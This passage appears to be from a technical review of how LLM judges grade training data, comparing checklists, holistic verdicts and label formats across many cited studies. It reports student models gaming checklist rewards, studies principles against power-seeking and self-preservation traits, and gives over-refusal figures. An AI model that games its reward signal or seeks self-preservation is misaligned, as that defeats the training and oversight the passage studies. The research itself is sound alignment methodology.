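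No published study seems to compare retrieved clauses with the full policy for filtering an assistant's training data. A developer could run one with a gold set in which the policy's writers have marked the clauses that decide each example. The same judge would grade every example three times, with the full policy, with retrieved clauses, and with one clause per call. Recording which clauses the search returned would separate retrieval failures from the judge's errors. Better retrieval wouldn't fix a wrong verdict if the judge already had the right clause.

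## Comparing checklists with overall judgments

With a *checklist*, the judge answers yes-or-no questions about each clause of the policy separately, and a formula chosen by the developer combines the answers into one decision. In *holistic grading*, the judge weighs the clauses itself and returns a single verdict or score.

### From a policy to a checklist

To make a checklist, a developer splits the policy into statements that are true or false of a response and decides when each one applies. The judge marks each applicable statement true or false, and a formula combines its answers.

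In the blood-pressure example, response A recommends 40 mg, B repeats the prescribed 20 mg, and C refuses to repeat any dose. Suppose the policy contains the dose clause and two more invented clauses, which tell the assistant to answer the user's question and not to lecture. The dose clause and its exception go into one statement, so the judge always sees them together.

| Statement | Weight | A | B | C |
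|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prescription dose in the response is one the user says their doctor prescribed | 2 | No | Yes | Doesn't apply |
| The response answers the user's question | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The response doesn't lecture the user | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under a *veto* rule, a single "no" rejects the response, so only B passes. If the developer applies the veto only to the dose statement, C also passes.

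A *weighted sum* adds up the weights of the statements marked "yes" and divides by the total weight of those that apply. B scores 1, A scores 3/5 = 0.6, and C scores 1/3 = 0.33. A, which breaks the dose clause, therefore outranks C, a refusal that complies with it, and would pass an acceptance threshold of 0.5. The dose statement would need a weight above 6 to put C ahead of A. If the developer counts a statement that doesn't apply as a "yes", C scores 0.6 and ties with A.

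A judge's mistakes also affect the two rules differently. Suppose the judge overlooks the carve-out and marks B "no" on the dose statement. The veto discards B, while the weighted sum gives it 0.6 and keeps it. But A, which contains a real violation, also scores 0.6, so any cutoff that keeps B keeps A too. A developer can combine the rules by giving serious prohibitions a veto and ranking the remaining responses by weighted sum. If the judge marks B correctly, the combined rule removes A and ranks B above C.

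### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built a checklist of this kind into reinforcement learning. Their example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and calls for one of three responses to each kind of request. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A soft refusal, for users at risk of self-harm, also acknowledges how the user feels. The assistant should comply with safe requests, even when the subject is sensitive.

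The team split these behaviors into 21 *propositions*, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology, criticizes the user, or contains disallowed content. Ranking rules specify which combinations are better. In a simplified version for requests that the assistant should refuse, a refusal without criticism ranks highest, followed by a refusal with criticism and then an answer that complies. For a safe request, a refusal ranks lowest.

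The judge answers "yes" or "no" about each proposition, and the method uses the probability of "yes" as a *feature*, a number that goes into the reward. Five more features estimate how likely the response is to belong to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The team multiplied the probabilities of the propositions that define each class, then rescaled the five products to add up to 1. For example, if the judge gives 90% to "refuses" and 80% to "doesn't criticize the user", a class defined by those two propositions has a product of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 before rescaling.

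The total reward is a linear formula:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

The helpfulness reward comes from an ordinary reward model. Each φ is a feature with weight w. Hard refusals use 20 features, soft refusals use 23, and compliant answers use 18.

To set the weights, the team had a model write four responses to each prompt: one ideal, two flawed, and one unacceptable. The ranking rules determined which should score higher. For every pair, the fitting procedure then reduced this penalty:

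max(0, 1 + reward of the worse response − reward of the better response)

If the better response scores 3.0 and the worse one 2.6, the penalty is 0.6. The penalty is zero when the better response leads by at least 1. About 300 prompts per category were enough, and the fitting took a few minutes on a laptop.

### How accurate the propositions were

The researchers built a gold set by labeling every proposition for 518 responses. Mean accuracy rose with judge size, from 43.8% for the smallest judge to 68%, 75%, and then 93.6% for the largest. The smallest judge did worse than random guessing, apparently because it answered "yes" too often. Its accuracy on threatening language was only 2.9%, even though few assistant responses contain threats.

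The largest judge, about the size of GPT-4, was right 99.6% of the time on threatening language but 82.9% of the time on whether a response fully complied with the request. The researchers tuned the judge's prompts by hand on the same gold set, so the judge may be less accurate on new examples.

Even 93.6% accuracy is too low to let every proposition veto a response. Hard refusals use 15 propositions, and if the errors were independent, the judge would get all 15 right only 37% of the time. The weighted formula was less affected by these errors. With the largest judge, it ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for compliant answers. With the smallest judge, the figures were 5%, 23% and 33%. These tests used responses with deliberately planted flaws, which are probably easier to rank than responses with a student's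 own mistakes.

### What the comparison with human labels doesn't isolate

Mu and colleagues trained one student model with these rewards, one with human safety labels, and one for helpfulness only. Researchers who knew the policy well then labeled the models' answers without being told which model had produced each one.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
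|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the two percentages. The student trained on human labels was the safest, but it had the lowest F1 because it refused so many safe requests. The student trained with Rule Based Rewards scored higher than the helpfulness-only student, but the difference is small enough to be chance. However, on 790 unsafe prompts from real users, Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier rated 95% of the Rule Based Rewards student's answers safe, compared with 86% for the helpfulness-only student, so the safety gain seems real.

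For the human baseline, annotators ranked several responses to each safe request, but only a third of those sets included a refusal as a bad example. The first student trained on this data refused every safe request in the test. The team then added refusals as bad examples and reported results for the repaired version. Better instructions to the annotators from the start might have produced a stronger baseline.

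The two methods also differed in their fine-tuning data. For a smaller student, fine-tuning on the rule-based method's model-written ideal responses alone raised F1 from 89.9 to 92.3, and adding the rule-based reward raised it to 94.1, so more than half of the gain came from those responses.

In a cleaner comparison, Mu and colleagues added the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human labels and kept the fine-tuning data the same. F1 for the smaller student rose from 85.7 to 93.9, which is good evidence that the reward itself helped. But they didn't train a student using a single overall score from the same judge under the same policy, so the study can't show that splitting the policy into propositions caused the gain. They write that models were more accurate at answering specific questions than at rating a response against a large policy, but they give no figures for this.

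The choice of weights had a modest effect on F1. Two sets of weights chosen by hand gave F1 scores of 93.1 and 92.9, close to the 94.1 from fitted weights, but they generally led to more refusals of safe requests.

### One general principle or several specific ones

A developer could also avoid a long list by giving the judge a broad principle. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, using traits such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. They wrote four principles for each of five traits, plus nine versions of a general principle to choose the response that was best for humanity. The same judge labeled the same pairs of responses under each set, using one randomly drawn principle per pair. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set of labels, so the two models differed only in the principles used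 to label their training data.

The researchers tested both reward models on questions with a harmless answer and a risky one. The general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits. They did worst on the trait of insisting on a self-identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait's connection to the good of humanity is less obvious. The general principles worked well only in the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters.

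On 500 comparisons involving ordinary harmful content, the general principles did better than the specific ones. The specific principles targeted the five traits and didn't mention toxic language or illegal advice, so the judge had little guidance on either.

This experiment tests how specific a rule should be, not whether a checklist beats holistic grading, since the judge saw one principle and gave one verdict in both conditions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) interprets the results as a trade-off in which specific principles give more control, while general principles leave the judge to fill in their meaning from its training data. A judge told to do what is best for humanity might prefer a response that repeats a prescribed dose or one that declines to, and the developer would have to test the judge to find out which.

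### The same judge with and without a checklist

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing checklists with overall judgments. The researchers had a model write a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. The model first looked at responses of varying quality, then listed the ways a response could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. A judge scored each response on each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a short program could check an item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the program's result also counted. The response with the higher weighted average became the preferred one in preference training.

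In another condition, the same judge used a nearly identical prompt to give 25 overall scores without a checklist. The table also includes Skywork, a reward model. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model meets specific requirements, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general quality.

| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
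| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge, overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

Training on the judge's overall scores made the student slightly worse on all five benchmarks, while training on the checklist scores improved it on all of them. The programs explain only part of the difference, because without them the checklist student still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, compared with 70.3 for the student trained on overall scores.

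One example suggests why the overall scores did so badly. A user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and the judge gave 100 both to a correct translation and to a garbled string of words from several languages. When the same judge used a checklist to check whether the text was in Spanish and was an accurate translation, it gave the correct translation 95 and the garbled text 0.

The checklists did much worse on safety. In a standard test of whether a reward gives the better of two responses a higher score, they were right on 71.4% of the safety pairs, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues wrote the checklists from users' instructions, not from a behavior policy, so a checklist for a harmful request may well reward fulfilling it. They say the method isn't a substitute for safety training.

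### Combining answers about many safety rules

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, did build a checklist for safety. Language models expanded the principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into 167 questions, grouped under 40 narrower topics. Of these, 42 are yes-or-no questions that act as vetoes, and the judge answers the other 125 with a letter grade. A topic scores −1 if the response fails any veto question, and otherwise receives its lowest grade, from 1 for an A to −1 for an F. The scores for each principle are then averages over its topics, and the basic reward is

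min(harmlessness, average of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness)

If the harmlessness score is −0.2 and the other two scores are 1, the average is 0.6 but the reward is −0.2, so being helpful can't make up for harm.

The formula doesn't guarantee that harmful responses get negative rewards whatever their other qualities, although Dineen and colleagues write that it does. If 13 harmlessness topics apply and a response fails one but gets top grades on the rest, its harmlessness score is (12 − 1)/13 = 0.85. The veto is absolute within a topic, but averaging across topics dilutes it, so a filter that needs an absolute veto has to apply it to the final result.

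The checklist still worked better than two reward models trained for the same number of steps. Starting from a model with its safety training removed, the checklist student gave unsafe answers to 26% of harmful prompts on six benchmarks, compared with 42% and 43% for the students trained with the reward models. However, the judges differed as well as the grading format. All three students also learned to draft, criticize and revise their answers. Without that step, the checklist student wrongly refused 23% of harmless requests, rather than under 1%.

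A developer also has to decide how much weight to give each rule. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to score about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. It found that when a rule's scores were more widely spread, they were worse at identifying the response people preferred. The paper measured spread by *entropy*, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of responses that receive each score. On one dataset, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96. *ENCORE* therefore gives less weight to rules with higher entropy, in proportion to e^(−H/2), and reports that this did better on safety comparisons than equal weights or a reward model trained to give one overall score.

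This weighting could go wrong in a policy filter, where checking each rule against gold labels is safer. A rule that gives every response the same score can't distinguish any two responses, but its entropy is 0, so it gets 2.2 times the weight of a rule that spreads its scores evenly over five values. With yes-or-no answers, entropy is highest when half of the candidates break the rule, so a rule that many candidates break would get a low weight even if the judge were always right about it. Li and colleagues also measured accuracy against people's general preferences, not against a policy.

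### Answering items together or separately

Even with a good checklist, the judge can mark items wrongly, and the way the developer prompts it affects how often this happens. Pan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when each call covered only one criterion. They also varied whether the judges explained their answers before giving them.

| Judge and setting | Answer only | Reasoning first |
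|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one criterion per call | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4.1, all criteria in one call | 63.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, one criterion per call | 69.0% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, all criteria in one call | 61.0% | 69.9% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points in every case. For GPT-4.1, separate calls without reasoning were still more accurate than a single call with reasoning, so a developer who has to choose between the two might do better with separate calls.

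Grading each criterion in a separate call and having the judge reason also brought different judges' results closer together. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 graded the same model's responses both ways. With all criteria in one call and no reasoning, the share of responses they judged to meet the criteria ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate calls and reasoning, it ranged from 62% to 74%.

Judges still found some criteria difficult when asked about each one separately. On the hardest criteria, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right only about 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 reached 85%, but it had helped to set the reference labels. Judges had the most trouble deciding whether a response stayed on topic, kept to an assigned role, followed a required format, completed the task, or met a general standard of quality. A behavior policy is likely to contain several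 of these criteria.

Pan and colleagues also had people label 506 criteria on which judges had disagreed. A majority vote was right on 69.5% of these, and the best single judge on 79.9%. Two further models that read the judges' reasons reached 85.4%, with an answer counting only if both agreed. When four strong judges all agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time, so a developer could run the two extra models only on disputed criteria.

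Putting all the checklist items in one call reduces prompt tokens less than it reduces calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), it cut each judge's requests from 5,003 to 1,021, but prompt tokens fell only to about a third of the original total. Separate calls can take a lot of compute during reinforcement learning. By Dineen and colleagues' formula, 167 questions about 5 answers to each of 16 prompts require 13,360 calls for every training update.

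Even with a short list, a judge can score criteria differently when it grades them together than when it grades them separately. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* includes a test with three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Qwen3-32B gave the same three scores both ways for only 41% of responses. Training it to match its separate scores raised this to 59%, but the same method didn't help that model on longer medical checklists.

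### What a checklist leaves out or counts twice

A judge using a checklist grades only the items on it. If the checklist omits the earlier clause about contacting a doctor when a treatment isn't working, response B gets a perfect score without mentioning the doctor. A holistic judge with the full policy could notice the omission. Dineen and colleagues acknowledge that failures outside their 167 questions may go unpenalized.

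Models trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit gaps in a checklist. Viswanathan and colleagues found that some student models wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added an item to every checklist for whether the response directly addressed the request and suited its context. This is a sensible fix, but such a broad item is a small overall judgment and is vague in the same way.

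A large checklist seems easier to exploit than Dineen and colleagues argue. They say a student would have to fool all 167 checks at once. But one model answers all the questions, so a phrase that misleads it on one may mislead it on many, and a student can raise an average score by fooling only some of the checks.

Checklists can also miss how rules affect one another. A developer can write some of these interactions into the formula. For the dose clause, the judge could answer three factual questions: whether the response states a dose, whether the user says their doctor prescribed one, and whether the two match. A program would then report a violation if the response states a dose and either of the other answers is "no". OpenAI's ranking rules work similarly. But someone has to anticipate each interaction, and the 57 rules that Liao and colleagues tested already form 1,596 pairs.

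Overlapping items count the same quality twice. If the developer adds another statement, "The response is useful," with a weight of 2, response A's score rises from 0.6 to 0.71 and its violation matters less. Overlap is common in real lists. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method to reduce 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15, and four of those 15 still concerned cultural sensitivity. Fitting the weights can partly correct for overlap, because the procedure can divide the weight between two similar items.

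Deciding which items apply also requires judgment. Response C's score in the example went from 0.33 to 0.6 only because the developer treated an inapplicable statement as a "yes". *Autorubric* (2026) gives its judge a third answer for cases it can't assess, and tells it to use that answer sparingly. A judge can still wrongly decide that a prohibition doesn't apply, and the response then isn't checked against it. A gold set should therefore label which items apply.

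### What an overall verdict hides

Holistic grading avoids these problems, but it makes errors harder to trace. If a judge scores response B at 4 out of 10, the developer can't tell from the score whether the judge missed the carve-out or lowered the score because of the tone. The judge can generate an explanation, but it may not give the real reason for the score. With a checklist, the developer can compare each answer with gold labels. Mu and colleagues did this and found that their judge was least accurate at judging whether a response fully complied.

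That advantage depends on having the labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether a model could clarify grading criteria without seeing human labels. With the clarified criteria, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with people.

### Where each has worked better

The evidence for checklists is strongest for instructions with several explicit requirements. On these, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a better student model with a judge's checklist grades than with the same judge's overall scores. A single overall score has worked better for qualities that are hard to list. On AlpacaEval, which tests general quality, the student trained with Skywork's overall scores beat the checklist student by more than 8 points. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that using checklists only for some questions sometimes improved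 evaluation, and that no single way of writing them was best for every judge and task.

A behavior policy contains both explicit clauses and broader guidance. "Don't recommend a dose the doctor didn't prescribe" suits a checklist, while "be warm" probably doesn't. None of these studies gave one judge the same full policy in both formats and compared the verdicts with labels from the people who wrote the policy. Until someone does, the case for using a checklist is reasonably strong for the explicit clauses but weak for the rest of the policy.

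## Comparing yes-or-no, scored and pairwise labels

One judge can produce three kinds of label, and the developer has to choose which to use. A *binary* label is a yes or no, an *ordinal* label is a score on an ordered scale such as 1 to 5, and a *pairwise* label marks the better of two responses.

### The same responses under each format

In the earlier blood-pressure example, response A recommends 40 mg, B repeats the prescribed 20 mg and C refuses. A fourth response, D, could recommend 80 mg. With binary labels, B and C pass because they comply with the dose clause, and A and D fail. These labels are enough for filtering, but they don't show that B is more useful than C.

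A pairwise label can rank B above C, but it can also rank A above D, where both responses recommend an unauthorized dose and D's is larger. Ranking A above D is correct, and a reward model may benefit from learning that a larger unauthorized dose is worse. But a developer who fine-tunes on the winner of each pair would teach the student to recommend A's dose of 40 mg.

Scores could express all of this, with 5 for B, 4 for C, 2 for A and 1 for D. The developer could then keep only candidates that score 4 or higher, rank the candidates, or turn them into pairs. This works only if the judge uses the scale consistently.

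How often the choice between yes-or-no and pairwise labels matters depends on the candidate responses. If each response independently has a 20% chance of violating the policy, then in a random pair both comply 64% of the time, both violate 4% of the time, and one does each 32% of the time. Yes-or-no labels can order only the pairs where one response complies and the other violates. A pairwise judge that can't declare a tie has to order the other 68% too.

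A reward model trained on pairwise labels also has no fixed passing score, because it learns only from the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of those scores wouldn't change the differences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that a score of −14.5 from such a model can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

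Some reinforcement learning methods compare each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. With binary rewards, if every answer in the group passes, every reward equals the average and the student learns nothing from that prompt. If each of eight independent answers has an 80% chance of passing, all eight pass for 17% of prompts. If each has a 97% chance, all eight pass for 78% of prompts.

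### Reading a label from token probabilities

A developer can derive a label from the probabilities the judge gives to each answer's tokens, as in Constitutional AI. A *hard label* records only the likelier answer, while a *soft label* records that answer's rescaled probability.

Soft labels keep the judge's uncertainty in the training data. If a judge prefers one response with 67% probability, the reward model's loss on that pair is lowest when the two scores differ by ln(0.67 / 0.33), about 0.7. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whether or not the judge was certain.

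For scores, the soft version is the average rating weighted by probability:

expected score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 5 × p(5)

A judge's expected score can hide uncertainty about whether an exception in the policy applies. A judge that can't determine this might assign a probability of one-half each to scores of 1 and 5. The expected score is then 3, the same as when a judge assigns all its probability to 3 for a borderline response. The variance is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a developer should record the variance too.

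Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, compared the scores judges write with ratings computed from the judges' output probabilities. When 12 judges scored responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. On benchmarks of response pairs, both the expected score (the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities) and the probability of "yes" matched or beat written 1-to-10 scores, by up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy. The probability of "yes" was worse at matching graded ratings because most of its values were close to 0 or 1, so it seems better suited to filtering than to measuring how good a response is.

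Some providers don't expose token probabilities, but a developer can ask the judge to state a probability instead. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports one test in which stated probabilities were closer to the judge's actual accuracy than token probabilities were, with an average gap of 0.12 compared with 0.27.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, used soft scores as a reward to train a small model on medical questions, with two judges scoring each answer against a rubric. The model scored 0.364 on a medical benchmark when trained with soft scores weighted toward the more confident judge, compared with 0.295 when trained with whole-number scores. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because the soft scores ran from 1 to 5 and the whole-number scores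 from 1 to 10. When the researchers measured confidence only by the probability of the most likely rating, ignoring how the remaining probability was spread, the model did worse than before training.

### What an "unsure" option adds

A judge that can only answer yes or no has to pick one even when it is uncertain. An "unsure" option lets the developer discard those examples or send them to a person. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* gives a similar reason for letting a judge express no preference: both responses may be equally right or equally wrong, and forcing a choice adds noise.

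"Unsure" and "tie" should lead to different training labels. A tie means that two responses are equally good, so a 50% label is appropriate. If the judge is unsure whether the carve-out covers response A, a 50% label for A against B would teach a reward model that a new dose is as acceptable as the prescribed one. It is better to drop the pair so that the model learns nothing from it.

Judges seem to use ties sensibly in some tasks. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare how relevant two texts were to a search. The models declared ties in roughly 24% to 45% of cases, more often when the texts were closer in relevance. When they chose a text, every model was right more than 85% of the time. Their confidence was almost the same for right and wrong choices, so in that task a tie was a much better warning than a low confidence score.

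Disagreement between judges can serve the same purpose. Liu and colleagues canceled the reward for any answer on which their two judges differed by more than about 1.2 points on a five-point scale. With one pair of judges, this affected about 5% of answers and raised the student's score from 0.307 to 0.347, slightly above the best single judge. But the results varied erratically with the cutoff. On a smaller test set, the student scored 0.330 when 5% of rewards were canceled, 0.273 when 2% were, and 0.314 when none were. Canceling 2% of rewards is unlikely to do that much harm, so chance differences between training runs may be large. Liu and colleagues also warn that the rule could remove cases in which one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the other misses.

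### Why a 100-point scale has about ten points

Judges use only a few of the values on a long scale. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges use five formats to grade the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts. On the 0-to-100 scale, the judges used at most 37 different values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five.

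Counting the values overstates how finely the scale distinguishes responses, because some values are rare. Gondara and colleagues calculate an effective number of levels, 1 / Σp², where p is the share of responses that receive each score. If half of all responses get 80 and half get 90, the scale has two effective levels. The table gives the range over the three judges for four of the formats. The last column shows how often the judge's top choice was also a top choice according to GPT-4's scores. Random selection would match 36% of the time.

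| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for first place | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Comparing every pair | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

Because of ties, a developer who keeps the best response to each prompt has to choose at random among the top-scoring responses for most prompts with a yes-or-no label, and for almost half with a 100-point scale. Pairwise comparison nearly eliminated ties but matched GPT-4 less often than the 100-point scale did. Position bias explains at least part of this gap, because the judges saw each pair in only one order.

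Most scores also cluster near the top of the scale. In Girrbach and colleagues' test, two of the judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in another 43%. On a ten-point scale, ties fell to 27%.

### Scores that don't carry over between prompts

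Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About three-quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts. The scores mostly reflected which prompts tend to get good responses, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to one prompt. Picking the highest-scoring response achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

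These differences between prompts can also skew which examples a filter with a single threshold keeps. If a judge grades more cautiously on medical questions, it might give a 7 to answers that correctly repeat a prescribed dose and a 9 to correct refusals of bomb requests. A threshold of 8 would remove every correct dose answer.

Undefined scale points add to the problem. Gondara and colleagues' prompt defines only 0 as unusable and 100 as flawless, so the judge must decide what 70 means. Defining the points helps only partly, because judges also respond to the numbers themselves. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the levels but kept each level's definition. After the researchers converted the scores back to the original numbering, the reversal still affected every judge to some degree.

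The range of the scale has a smaller effect. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 people and six models scored 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average person and the average model was 0.853 on a 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100, and 0.805 on 0 to 10, where 1 means identical scores. The best scale varied by task, but with 25 items per task those differences could be chance. Raters could also give fractions, so the result doesn't show that six levels are better than 101.

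*PersistBench* (2026) compared scales of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples and found that three judges all gave the same score most often on the five-point scale, 40% of the time. This is weak support for a short scale, because having fewer options also makes agreement by chance more likely.

### A five-point policy scale that measures several things

The harmfulness prompt in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* gives a definition for every point, which should make its scores easier to interpret. But the definitions change subject as the score rises:

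| Score | Definition, in brief | What separates it from the score below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines or redirects the user | |
| 2 | Gives a warning or general information | Whether the response declines |
| 3 | Engages with the request without precautions | Whether it shows caution |
| 4 | Includes explicitly prohibited content | Whether it contains a violation |
| 5 | Does everything the user wanted | Whether it fulfills the request |

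A response can be high on one of these features and low on another. One student model warned at length that its answer might be harmful, then listed ways to convince a trauma victim that the trauma never happened. The warning fits the definition of a 2, but the list fits a 5. The judge gave the response a 5, which seems right, but the scale doesn't specify which feature takes priority.

Another model gave 52 nearly identical, useless suggestions when a user asked for advice on stealing from an office. That answer also got a 5 because the model tried to do what the user asked. The researchers therefore scored writing quality separately and treated answers with at least a 4 on both scales as the most dangerous.

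Averages can mislead because the steps between scores aren't equal. On one set of prompts, a student model trained on human data averaged 2.96 for harmfulness, and one trained on data from several large models averaged 2.94. Yet the second student scored 4 or 5 on 50.8% of its answers, compared with 48.4% for the first. A developer who wants to discard violations only needs to know whether an example scores at least 4, which is a yes-or-no question about prohibited content.

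Separate labels for prohibited content, caution and fulfillment would preserve the information that the single score combines. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, describes a related approach that records credit for good features separately from deductions for errors.

### When comparison helps and when it misleads

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether style distracts judges more when they compare responses than when they score them. Each of the 400 prompts had a question and three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote responses that followed all three instructions, then rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open models judged the responses and were told to consider only the instructions, so the right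 verdict was a tie.

On a 1-to-7 scale, the judges gave both versions the same score 85% to 93% of the time. In direct comparisons, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the losing responses in pairs from MT-Bench, a set of general questions. The judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time in direct comparisons and 9% of the time with scores.

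A judge that gave every response a 7 would also look stable in both of these tests, but another experiment rules that out as the full explanation. In that experiment, the assertive response broke one, two or three of the instructions, and the plain one followed them all. Two large judges still reliably identified the better response when scoring, but became much less accurate when comparing, especially when the assertive response broke only one or two instructions.

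Landesberg found an advantage for comparing responses directly over scoring them separately. GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 60% of 7,000 pairs, but declared a tie in only 4% when it compared them directly. Choosing by comparison achieved 61% of the possible improvement over random choice, against 21% for choosing by score. Where the scores tied but the reference labels did not, GPT-5 picked the better response by comparison 78.5% of the time. The set included 500 easy pairs, which raised the overall figures, and comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four candidates.

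The two results are compatible because comparing responses makes small differences visible, whether or not they matter. Landesberg's pairs usually differed in quality, while those in Tripathi and colleagues' first test differed only in style. When two responses both comply with a clause, a policy judge is in the same situation as in Tripathi and colleagues' test.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports that ties made a stronger judge's scores less accurate than a weaker judge's. The stronger judge was more accurate when ranking situations, but it gave so many scores of 0 or 9 that half the pairs tied.

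The label format can change which model's outputs a judge rates highest. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Llama-3.1-70B judged news summaries written by itself and other models. When it compared summaries in pairs, it preferred its own most (0.80, compared with 0.72 for Qwen's). When it scored each summary separately, it gave Qwen's a higher average than its own, 4.56 to 4.40. A developer whose judge also wrote some of the candidates should check whether the format changes the ranking.

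Pairwise labels can also contradict one another. Tripathi and colleagues found that a judge comparing responses from a general dataset sometimes preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. This happened in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. A reward model that assigns each response one number can't reproduce such a cycle.

### Training on yes-or-no answers to principles

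Wang and colleagues developed *Binary Flexible Feedback*, which trains a reward model to judge whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity or accuracy. They chose binary answers because people disagree about what separates a score of 3 from a 4. The model grades one response at a time because comparing pairs can introduce position bias.

The labels came from written feedback by human annotators on about 40,000 prompts with two responses each. A model extracted the principles in each comment and marked each one as satisfied, not satisfied or partly satisfied, quoting the comment as evidence. The researchers dropped the "partly" labels (13.8% of the total) and kept only principles that all three annotators had raised in similar words. That left about 33,000 examples.

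The reward is the log-odds of "yes":

reward = ln p(yes) − ln p(no)

If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1, a response with a 90% chance of "yes" gets a log-odds score of 2.2, and one with a 99% chance gets 4.6. In reinforcement learning, going from 90% to 99% raises the reward slightly more than going from 50% to 90%, although the judge may only be more confident.

The researchers compared this model with one trained on pairwise preferences for the same prompts and responses:

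| Training labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preferences | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| Yes or no, always "helpfulness" | 79.9% | 71.4% | – |
| Yes or no, many principles | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |

The middle row suggests that most of the gain on the first two benchmarks came from naming specific principles rather than from the yes-or-no format. The full model also received a suitable principle for each category of test question, which the pairwise model couldn't use.

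That is still encouraging for a policy judge, because a policy clause is a stated principle. But more than half of the 1,414 different principles were single words, and none of these benchmarks tests exceptions. Dropping the "partly" labels may also have removed many of the borderline cases that a policy judge has to decide.

### Whether the format changes the student

Gondara and colleagues also fine-tuned small student models on data selected using each label format. For each format, they used one judge's labels to choose the best response to each prompt, then kept the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those responses as training sets. Including baselines and repeated runs, they trained 66 students. Four other judges then compared the students' answers with strong reference answers.

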